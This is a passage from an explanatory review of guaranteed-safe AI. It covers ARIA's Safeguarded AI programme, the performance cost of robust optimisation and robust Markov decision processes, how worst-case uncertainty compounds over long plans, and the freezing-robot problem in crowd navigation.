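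Gene therapies could pass this version of the screen, but unlike the first version, it would let people order the DNA for a virus that enters human cells, provided that society could stop the virus from spreading. A proof would have to show that monitoring would detect an outbreak early, that clinics could produce enough antibody and that the virus would not mutate to escape the antibody. The model would then have to cover hospitals and public behaviour as well as molecules. Ammann says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities and offers it as an illustration.

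Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and build the synthesis machine so that it provably makes nothing else. The machine would not need to model biology, only to check each sequence against the list, which is easy. But researchers would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence, and the safety of the list would depend on the board's judgement.

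### What ARIA planned and what it changed

ARIA's programme was meant to test whether a system could have a guarantee and still perform well. Dalrymple looked for early applications in areas that scientists understand and can measure, and where small differences in starting conditions do not make prediction hopeless. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of interacting parts, as it does in balancing a power grid. In such areas, a model may not need to be very broad to be sound.

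Under the plan, researchers would train a controller for a complex system and prove limits on its probability of causing harm. In simulation, this controller would have to perform better than ordinary controllers without a guarantee and cope better with adverse events. Other teams would then deploy such systems in the real world.

Dalrymple's broader strategy could work even if safety guarantees made AI much less useful. He argued that countries might agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees if this preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI and the necessary research took less than 15 years. The argument uses a simplified model of two competitors, and the 5% is a condition for cooperation, not a measurement of what verified systems can achieve.

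In spring 2025, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare proposals for the machine-learning part of the programme. One team would later receive £18 million to carry out the work. ARIA cancelled the £18 million award when applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says he would probably have selected no team. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated project. ARIA decided to expand its modelling and verification tools instead.

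ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects could continue. It had hypothesised that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. ARIA says rapid progress disproved this, making stronger cyber defences more urgent. Dalrymple also expected quicker feedback in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations and water systems.

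The May 2026 thesis confirms that the £18 million has moved to the tools. Ammann says the speed of AI progress is one reason for the change. She also says that timely international agreement to use AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the specifications may still limit harm relative to doing nothing.

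None of these reasons concerns whether sound models proved too cautious to be useful, so the change provides little evidence about the tradeoff. But it ended the machine-learning project that was supposed to compare controllers with and without guarantees.

Ammann cites earlier evidence that verification can work in software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Larger programs have tended to take far more effort to prove correct, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that effort. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

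ARIA's project descriptions do not yet include a result that combines a proved guarantee with a measurement of task performance, though the teams may have published some in their own papers. One team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. It is now working with companies to build and test systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

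## The cost of guarding against every model in a set

Researchers in optimisation, control and planning have studied for decades how much performance they must give up to get a guarantee. Their problems are simpler than modelling a power grid and the people in it, because the planner knows the equations and is uncertain only about some of the numbers in them. But like the verifier of a world model, they accept a decision only if it is acceptable under every model in an uncertainty set. The loss in performance depends largely on which errors the set allows to occur together.

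### A budget for bad luck

Suppose a substation supplies 100 buildings. At the evening peak, each building draws 10 kW on average but may draw up to 2 kW more or less. The strictest way to plan for this, which the operations researcher Allen Soyster worked out in 1973, is to assume that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. The substation then needs a capacity of 1,200 kW, which is 20% above average demand at the peak. If the ranges are right, it cannot overload, but it needs the full 1,200 kW only if all 100 buildings draw 12 kW at the same time.

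In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the planner set a limit, $\Gamma$, on how many of the $n$ uncertain numbers can take their worst values at once. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ ignores the uncertainty, and $\Gamma = n$ gives Soyster's worst case. In the example, each unit of $\Gamma$ adds 2 kW, so the substation needs $1000 + 2\Gamma$ kW.

If at most $\Gamma$ buildings depart from their average, the plan holds for certain. If more do, it will probably still hold, because some buildings draw less than average while others draw more. When the errors are independent and symmetric around the average, the probability that the plan fails is at most

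$$e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}.$$

For 100 buildings and a 1% limit, this gives a budget of 30.4 and a capacity of 1,061 kW. Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, which lowers the budget to 24.3 and the capacity to 1,049 kW. The margin is then 5% instead of 20%. As with the electric cars, the margin shrinks as the group grows, from 17% for 10 buildings to 1% for 2,000.

In one numerical example, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items under a weight limit of 4,000, and each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%.

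| Budget | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 0% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 2.4% |
| 200 (Soyster) | 0% | 5.5% |

The first 1.5% of lost value reduces the risk from about 50% to 0.57%, and the remaining 4% removes only that last 0.57%.

These figures, like the electricity company's, assume that the errors are independent. On a freezing evening, heating use may rise in all 100 buildings at once, and a substation built for 1,049 kW would overload. Bertsimas and Sim suggest modelling such errors as the combined effect of a few independent sources, such as the weather, and applying the budget to those sources, which requires the planner to know what they are.

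A budget also doesn't make a plan less conservative when the plan relies on fewer uncertain numbers than the budget allows to vary. If the best load consists of 20 heavy items, a budget of 36.8 lets all 20 be overweight, which is the same as Soyster's worst case.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) had studied ellipsoidal sets in *Robust Convex Optimization*. An ellipsoid limits the sum of the squared errors, so a few errors can be large, but not all of them. For the substation, the standard bound for an ellipsoid gives the same 1,061 kW as the simpler bound for the budget. A linear problem stays linear under a budget, but an ellipsoid turns it into a somewhat harder kind of problem that computers can still solve efficiently.

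Neither set is a sound model in the strict sense, since both leave out the evening on which every building peaks. The planner gets a bound on the probability of such evenings in exchange for the lower margin, and that bound is only as reliable as the assumptions about how the errors are related.

### Errors that cannot form a loop

In control engineering, a tighter test can accept more controllers while still covering everything that might happen. A controller measures what a system is doing and keeps correcting it. If the model of the system is wrong, each correction can lead to a larger one until the system is out of control. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the real system as one of a set of systems centred on a nominal model, and the engineer wants a proof that the controller keeps all of them stable.

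The simplest proof lumps all the modelling error into one unstructured block. The block is a matrix $\Delta$ that may have any entries as long as its overall size stays below a limit. A second matrix, $M$, describes how the rest of the system, including the controller, carries signals from the block's outputs back to its inputs. Assuming that the nominal system is stable, an error can make it unstable only if, at some frequency,

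$$\det(I - M\Delta) = 0.$$

No $\Delta$ smaller than $1/\bar\sigma(M)$ can do this. $\bar\sigma(M)$ is the largest singular value of $M$, which is the most that $M$ can amplify any combination of signals.

Consider a pipeline with two pumps, and suppose that at one frequency

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 10 means that an error in the upstream pump reaches the downstream pump ten times as strong, and the 0 means that no error travels back. The largest singular value is about 10.02, so the unstructured test certifies the controller only if errors are below about 10%. If the engineer knows each pump's response only to within 30%, the test does not certify the controller.

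At this frequency, the failure is a false rejection. Instability requires a loop, and the unstructured block contains errors in which the downstream pump's signal leaks into the upstream pump. With the amplification of 10 in the other direction, a leak of about 10% is enough to close the loop. But the engineer has no reason to expect any leak, because each pump's error depends only on its own signal. The possible errors are then diagonal matrices with entries $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the determinant becomes

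$$(1 - 0.5\,\delta_1)(1 - 0.5\,\delta_2).$$

This is zero only when one of the errors reaches 200%. The unstructured test had understated the tolerable error by a factor of 20.

Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, base their test on a quantity that respects this structure, the structured singular value:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the given structure and } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}.$$

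For the pumps, $\mu$ is 0.5. They call this measure "nonconservative" because it accepts a controller exactly when every system in the engineer's set is stable. The measure can also cover performance requirements, such as keeping the pressure within a range, by treating each requirement as one more uncertain block. "Nonconservative" describes only the test, and the set is still too broad if the engineer says 30% when the pumps are accurate to 5%.

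The standard tests represent an error with a complex number, which allows it to delay a signal as well as strengthen or weaken it. Some uncertain quantities, such as a mass or a resistance, are always real, and *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) reviews tests that use this further structure. For example, if $M$ is the single number $0.5i$, a complex error $\Delta$ of size 2 can make $1 - M\Delta$ zero, but no real error of any size can.

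The tighter test takes more computation. The largest singular value is easy to compute even for large matrices, but finding $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard, and the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parts. Engineers therefore calculate an upper bound on $\mu$, which is safe to use but may lead them to reject some good controllers.

Engineers can find such a limit by changing the units, among other ways. If the engineer measures the downstream pump's signals in units a hundred times larger, the 10 in the matrix becomes 0.1, while the pipeline and the two separate errors stay the same. The largest singular value falls to 0.55, so the simple test now certifies errors of up to 181%. A computer can search efficiently for the best units. The resulting limit is exact for up to three separate complex errors, but with more it may be lower than the true limit.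 For real parameters, engineers can close this gap by splitting the ranges into ever smaller pieces, which seems practical for problems with fewer than about 100 parameters.

### Planning against the worst probabilities

An AI system that takes many actions in a row faces uncertainty about how each action changes its situation. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) points out that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

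A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table $P$ with a set of tables $\mathcal{P}$. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

where $R$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. To apply this to safety, one can set the reward to $-1$ for harm and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the worst case then gives the highest probability of harm in the set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build the set from past observations so that it contains the true table with a chosen probability, say 95%. The policy then does at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least that probability.

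Grand-Clément (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the worst table is NP-hard in general, even when the policy is fixed. The proof builds a planning problem whose worst case reveals whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is known to be hard to determine.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid this difficulty by assuming that the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the probabilities in one state can take any of their allowed values whatever the probabilities are in the other states. (In the same way, a rectangle contains every allowed width combined with every allowed height.) In the strictest version, this also holds between the actions within a state. The planner can then look for the worst case one state and one action at a time:

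$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the guaranteed value of being in state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of probabilities allowed for action $a$ in that state. The planner starts with any guess for $v$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. For one common kind of set, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) found that robustness came at "practically no extra computing cost".

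Grand-Clément proves that working state by state gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discounting and starting point only if the set is rectangular, or becomes rectangular when one adds all mixtures of its members.

### One wind, two valleys

Suppose a drone carries blood samples through two valleys. The wind will blow all day from either the west or the east, but the planner does not know which. A west wind gives the drone a 2% chance of crashing in the first valley and none in the second. An east wind reverses these chances. The specification allows at most a 3% chance of a crash.

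| Wind in the first valley | Wind in the second valley | Possible? | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | West | Yes | 2% |
| East | East | Yes | 2% |
| East | West | No | 0% |
| West | East | No | 3.96% |

The verifier certifies the flight when it checks only the two possible models. But the smallest rectangular set that contains both also contains the other two, because it lets the wind differ between the valleys. The worst case in that set is 3.96%, so the verifier rejects a safe flight. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes rectangular sets as "quite conservative" because they allow no relation between the transition probabilities in different states. The effect can also build up over long plans.

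A rectangular set also prevents the planner from using what the drone learns in flight. If the drone measures a west wind in the first valley, the second must be calm, but a planner using the rectangular set can't infer anything about the second valley's wind from the first's.

Rectangularity can also lead the planner to a worse policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and a single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. In the first state, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, it can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average. A planner with a rectangular set assumes $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, so it picks the safe action and can guarantee at most 0.

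A planner who knows that $p$ is the same in both states can do better by tossing a coin between the safe action and the gamble. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. A high $p$ hurts the agent in the first state but helps it in the second, so the coin toss works as a hedge.

### Sets that allow fewer coincidences

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, apply the idea of a budget to planning. Their set lets the probabilities depart from a nominal table at most $k$ times during a run. If both valleys are calm in the nominal table and $k$ is 1, the drone's worst case is one dangerous valley, so the risk is 2% and the flight passes. The planner only has to add a count of departures so far to each state, which multiplies the number of states by $k+1$.

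The counter is useful only if the agent can tell that a departure has happened. The drone can measure the wind, but Grand-Clément notes that an agent normally sees only which state comes next, not how likely it was. The kind of policy also affects how hard the problem is to solve. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that finding the best policy that never randomises is NP-hard, even with two stages and a single reward that may depart from its nominal value.

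A generalisation called k-rectangularity replaces the counter with a record of what the agent has learned. For the drone, the record has three possible entries, since the wind in the next valley may be unknown, known to be west or known to be east. The number of states at most triples, and the planner gets the correct 2%. But some sets need very many possible entries, and the method works only for plans of limited length.

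Less restrictive sets can link the errors for different actions in one state while still treating each state separately. Suppose an agent has two actions, each with an estimated value of 100, and the planner knows that the errors in the two estimates add up to at most 10. If the agent always picks the same action, the planner must assume that the whole error falls on it and can guarantee only 90. If the agent tosses a coin, the planner can guarantee an average of 95. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lowers the computation such sets need by reducing the worst-case calculation in each state to a small number of well-structured problems. Users may still object to random choices. Grand-Clément mentions health care, where it may be hard to explain why chance partly decided a patient's treatment.

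Some of the proposed sets are less of an improvement than they seem. The 2018 paper lets different states share a few underlying factors, each with its own uncertainty. In his 2026 notes, Grand-Clément gives a proof, found by ChatGPT, that planning with such sets is NP-hard in general, even with one factor. Planning becomes tractable if rewards do not depend on the next state, but then every fixed policy has exactly the same worst case as under the rectangular version of the set, which lets the factors vary separately for each state. This is because the worst next states are the same wherever the agent starts, so one choice of factors is worst for all states at once. Sharing factors therefore makes the worst case no less pessimistic, though it may still help if it lets the planner pool data and so narrow the uncertainty in every state.

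*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proposes a mixed design, in which some states share factors and others are independent, for planners who believe that only some states are related. Under the same condition on rewards, Grand-Clément finds that the design's worst cases again match those of a set that is rectangular between states, and he suggests that working with the rectangular set directly may be easier.

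*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of sets that put a single limit on the total error across all states. It argues that the usual hardness proof relies on far more uncertainty than practical problems have. When the limit is small, the adversary's task resembles packing a knapsack with a small budget, which is much easier to solve. This does not help when the limit must be large to cover the actual uncertainty, as it may be for a system in unfamiliar surroundings.

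A planner can also recover some usefulness without changing the set of models. Suppose two routes have the same worst-case risk of 2%, but one is half an hour faster in ordinary weather. A planner that optimises only for the worst case may return either. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) breaks such ties in favour of policies that also do well when the probabilities are not the worst possible. The guarantee stays the same, but the method does not permit any action that the worst case has already ruled out.

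### What the structure rests on

In the pipeline and valley examples, the verifier rejected safe decisions because it guarded against combinations of errors that could not happen. The designer can often make such a verifier more useful without assuming that any single error is smaller, but must know which errors are related and often do a harder calculation. The substation's worst evening could happen, however, so the planner can save capacity only by accepting a small risk of it.

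Knowledge about structure can be wrong, like any other part of the model. If the wind turns at midday, the drone may meet a west wind in the first valley and an east wind in the second. Its risk is then 3.96%, and the verifier that certified the flight has made a false acceptance. The rectangular set would have included this combination of winds. A designer who replaces it with a tighter set therefore needs evidence that the wind does not turn, and studying each valley separately cannot provide that evidence.

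## How worst-case uncertainty grows over long plans

The drone's flight had only two stages, so its verifier had to check only four combinations of wind. In a longer plan, each step starts from wherever the last one left the drone, so a verifier that covers every case has to carry forward the uncertainty from every earlier step. As a result, a model that is accurate over one step may allow almost any outcome after fifty steps.

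### Errors that compound

Suppose the drone flies along a single valley, and the verifier tracks how far it may be from its planned path. Each second, a gust can push it up to $w$ metres to either side. An existing deviation can also grow by itself, for example because the crosswind is stronger away from the middle of the valley. Let $L$ be the most by which one step can multiply an existing deviation. If the drone starts exactly on course, its largest possible deviation $e_n$ after $n$ steps satisfies

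$$e_0 = 0, \qquad e_{n+1} \le L e_n + w.$$

The bound is $w$ after one step and $w + Lw$ after two. Continuing in this way gives

$$e_n \le w(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = w\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $nw$ if $L = 1$. These are the bounds in metres when $w$ is 1:

| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

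When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the bound levels off at $w/(1-L)$. When $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and a more accurate model allows only slightly longer plans. With $L = 1.1$, for example, if $w$ is halved, the bound reaches 1,164 metres after 58 steps instead of 50.

The bound assumes that every gust pushes the same way at full strength. If $L$ is 1 and each gust is equally likely to push the drone 1 metre left or right, independently of the others, the typical drift after 50 steps is about 7 metres, compared with the bound of 50 metres. But a steady wind from one side would produce the full 50.

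Using one value of $L$ for the whole plan can also be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose deviations alternately double and halve from one step to the next. After ten steps, a verifier that uses $L = 2$ throughout gets a bound of 1,023 metres, while one that uses the right factor at each step gets an equally sound bound of 7.5 metres.

### Boxes around rotating sets

The shape a verifier uses to represent the possible states can make the uncertainty grow further. Boxes are convenient because they need only a range for each quantity. Suppose a system has two quantities, each between −1 and 1, so the possible states form a square. Each step rotates every state by 45 degrees around the centre, roughly as the position and speed of a swinging pendulum change together. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original, and its corners contain states that the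 system cannot reach. At the next step the verifier rotates this whole box and encloses it again, which widens it by the same factor.

After eight steps, the real states are back in the original square, but the box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect. The example has no gusts and no uncertainty about the rotation, so the verifier causes all of the growth. Shorter steps make the growth worse. Each step that turns the states by $\theta$ degrees multiplies the box's width by $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, so after a full circle in steps of one degree the box is about 480 times as wide.

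A verifier can avoid this by using shapes that can rotate. A common choice is the zonotope, which *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) defines by a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$ called generators:

$$\mathcal Z = \Bigl\{c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\Bigr\}.$$

The square is a zonotope with two generators, one along each axis. The verifier can rotate the square exactly by rotating its centre and generators. It can also add a set of possible gust disturbances exactly, by appending that set's generators to the list.

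The list of generators then gets longer at every step. If each step adds two, the square has 102 after 50 steps. Merging some of them saves time but reintroduces a little wrapping. Some operations also produce sets that zonotopes can't represent exactly. For example, the smallest convex set containing two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so the verifier has to use a larger zonotope that contains both.

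Nonlinear systems cause more trouble because their equations can bend a zonotope into a shape that no zonotope matches. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) encloses the approximation error in a separate set, which again adds states that may not occur. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) notes that for many systems, no algorithm can compute the reachable states exactly, and instead computes a set that contains only states the system can reach. If this inner set includes an unsafe state, the system can reach that state. If only the outer set does, the refusal may be due to wrapping, and a more precise shape might remove it.

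### A model that may be wrong at each step

Guarantees also weaken over long plans when the model may be wrong at each step. If the probability of error is at most $\epsilon$ per step, Dalrymple and colleagues give a guarantee of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%. To keep the guarantee at 99%, the modeller would have to show that $\epsilon$ is at most about 1 in 100,000.

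The formula multiplies the chances for each step, so $\epsilon$ must bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has made none so far. If $\epsilon$ bounds only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero here, because every possible run could contain one error, at a step that varies between runs. If instead the model is either right throughout a run or wrong throughout it, the plan is safe with probability 99.9%. The modeller therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

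The 37% is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, since it counts every model error as a disaster and many would be harmless. But assuming the same $\epsilon$ at every step may be optimistic over a long plan. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so a model that fits the first hundred steps may fit the last hundred less well. A designer can instead prove safety over only a few steps at a time, provided a safe fallback is always reachable.

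### Planning reactions

Much of the growth in uncertainty disappears if the verifier takes into account that the system will observe what happens and respond. Suppose the drone must be within 1 metre of the middle of the valley after two steps. At each step the controller chooses a sideways movement $u$, and then a gust $w$ moves the drone 1 metre left or right. After two steps, the drone's position is

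$$x_2 = u_0 + w_0 + u_1 + w_1.$$

If the controller has to fix both movements in advance, both gusts may push the same way. The best it can guarantee is a deviation of 2 metres, so the verifier rejects the flight. If the controller can observe the first gust before choosing $u_1$, it can cancel that gust and guarantee 1 metre:

$$\min_{u_0,\,u_1}\ \max_{w_0,\,w_1} |x_2| = 2, \qquad \min_{u_0}\ \max_{w_0}\ \min_{u_1}\ \max_{w_1} |x_2| = 1.$$

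The possible gusts are the same in both calculations, so the flight becomes certifiable without anyone dismissing a possibility.

Many robots replan as they go. In receding horizon control, a robot plans some way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then replans from what it observes. But if each plan assumes that no more observations will come, the calculation still includes all the uncertainty of a fixed sequence of actions. The robot may then not start a journey it could have completed safely by adjusting on the way.

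Planning every reaction in full is rarely practical. With two possible gusts per second, a 50-second flight has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, sequences of gusts. In 2005, the control engineer David Mayne and two colleagues published a widely used way around this, known as tube model predictive control. The planner chooses a single path $z$ and planned controls $v$ as if there were no gusts. A simple correction then keeps the real state $x$ near the path:

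$$u = v + K(x - z).$$

If deviations would grow by 10% per second without correction and $K = -0.3$, the deviation after each step is 80% of the previous one plus the new gust. This is the $L = 0.8$ column of the table, so the drone stays within 5 metres of its path however long it flies. This 5-metre region around the path is the tube.

The tube requires tighter constraints on the plan. If the valley leaves 20 metres on either side of its middle, the planned path has to stay within 15 metres of the middle. The corrections can use up to $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ metres per second of sideways speed, so if the drone can manage 4, the plan may use only 2.5. The plan also can't go through a gap 8 metres wide, although the drone would fit through it on a calm day. Without corrections, however, the verifier could certify only 11 seconds of flight, because the bound passes 20 metres at the twelfth step.

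A stronger correction would narrow the tube, but sensor noise and delays limit how strongly a real drone can correct. If gusts can push the drone up to 4 metres, the tube fills the valley and leaves no usable plan. The guarantee also depends on the drone measuring its position well and on no gust exceeding the assumed limit.

### The freezing robot

Feedback keeps the drone near its path because the drone's own movements reduce its deviation. A robot crossing a crowd can correct its own position in the same way, but it also has to predict where people will go. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

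Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the usual starting point, a Kalman filter that assumes each person keeps walking at the same velocity apart from random accelerations. It represents uncertainty about someone's position and velocity by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Without new measurements, this grows at each step as

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = F\,\Sigma_t F^{\top} + W,$$

where $F$ describes steady walking and $W$ the random accelerations. Like the drone's bound, it multiplies the old uncertainty and adds more. Suppose a pedestrian's velocity in any direction typically changes by 0.3 metres per second each second. The standard deviation of the predicted position is then 0.3 metres after one second, 2.2 after five and 5.9 after ten. With several people nearby, the regions they might occupy soon cover the floor.

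Several researchers tried to keep the robot from freezing by building more detailed models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick held the predicted uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would measure again before it got close. Trautman found that this works in sparse crowds, but he argues that in dense ones the robot would freeze even if it knew exactly where everyone was going to walk.

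His proof scores each robot path by its length plus penalties for collisions, so lower scores are better. Even when the robot knows everyone's future path, it has to fit its own path into the remaining space. As more people enter a fixed area, that space shrinks and the lowest available score rises. Uncertainty about their paths can only make this worse.

Planning reactions does not solve the problem either. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, present a bound that applies even to the best possible policy, one that responds ideally to every future observation:

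$$\text{cost of the best policy} \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\text{robot path}} \text{cost, knowing everyone's future path}\Bigr].$$

No policy can do better than one that knows the future, so if the right-hand side is prohibitively high, the best policy freezes too.

Both arguments assume that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. If three people approach shoulder to shoulder, such a forecast, even if perfect, leaves no gap between them, and the robot has to go around. But they would probably move apart to let it through. The forecast therefore includes collisions that people would prevent, and modeling each person's walking in more detail will not remove them.

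### Modelling mutual avoidance

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over whole paths for the robot and for each person. It then multiplies these distributions by a factor that makes near-collisions unlikely. For every pair $i, j$ and every time $\tau$, this factor includes the term

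$$1 - \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}(\tau)^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between the two. Trautman set $h$ to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other and $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 0.99. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the term is 0.01 for two agents in the same place, 0.40 at distance $h$ and 0.99 at distance $3h$. The most likely combination of paths may then be one in which two people each step slightly aside and the robot passes between them. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

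In the joint model, neither the robot nor the crowd has priority. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will make way for whatever path the robot chooses, because he expects that a robot planning as if it controlled the crowd would be aggressive and possibly dangerous.

### Five planners in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested whether this helps by sending a robot through a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. It had to travel 6 metres across an area of about 20 square metres, with 5 to 30 people present. The customers followed no script, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488.

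An operator followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe. The noncooperative planner predicted each person separately but allowed for several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter. The researchers tested the cooperative model with and without multiple destinations.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
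|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative, several destinations | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman concludes that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, but it also faced denser crowds. The last column adjusts for this by applying each cooperative planner's failure rate at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, using the counts in Trautman's thesis. After this adjustment, the best cooperative planner was unsafe about half as often as the noncooperative one. Even the cooperative planner with cruder predictions of individuals did better than the noncooperative one, which supports the claim that individual prediction was not the main problem.

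Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three planners usually failed. Six human drivers completed 85 runs by remote control without an emergency stop. Trautman's description of his planner as comparable to the human drivers can therefore apply only to how quickly it finished its successful runs. He was also the safety operator in every run, so he decided which runs were unsafe in a test of his own method, and his presence near the robot may have affected how people behaved.

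Excessive caution made the noncooperative robot less safe. Its model did not account for people making room, so it often crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The fifth planner only moved straight ahead and predicted half a second into the future, about the time it needed to stop. This short horizon kept its predictions from spreading, but in a dense crowd the robot hardly moved until people had left. It completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

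### When people do not make room

The cooperative model makes the robot more useful by treating some possible behaviour as unlikely. But someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and one cafeteria customer deliberately kept moving in front of the robot. Trautman expects the robot to recover as it gets closer, because observations that a person is not yielding will outweigh the model's initial assumption. The cafeteria robot had time for this, since it travelled at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A faster machine might be too close to stop by the time the evidence was clear.

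Trautman also tried a method called reciprocal velocity obstacles, which guarantees that robots will not collide if they all follow it. In the cafeteria, it was unsafe even with a single pedestrian, and sometimes the robot seemed not to respond to a person walking straight at it. He blames noisy tracking and the assumption that people choose their velocities by the method's rule. *TASC* (2026) points out that a related method, ORCA, assumes each agent makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. If a person makes no adjustment, the robot's half may not be enough.

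None of these planners offers a proof of safety around real people. If a verifier checked every behaviour a person might choose, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, it would have to include people who never yield, and the robot would freeze again in a dense crowd. To certify a path between two people, the designer has to rule out the possibility that they never yield, or justify a limit on its probability. The cafeteria results show that yielding was common enough to help, but they do not provide such a limit.

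### Crowd navigation since then

Later methods have reduced freezing without eliminating it. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the zones where a robot could get stuck and steers the robot around them. Trautman and Patel tested planners that learn by trial and error in simulation. One, CADRL, still froze, while another, SARL, kept moving but collided too often for them to recommend it.

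Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, still describe freezing as a key problem. Their robot looks for a group of pedestrians going its way and follows them, while a short-horizon controller handles its immediate movements. The robot relies less on people yielding, because the group has already opened a path, but it needs a suitable group to follow. In tests on recorded crowds and on simulated people who reacted to the robot, HiCrowd was safer and more efficient than the alternatives and froze less.

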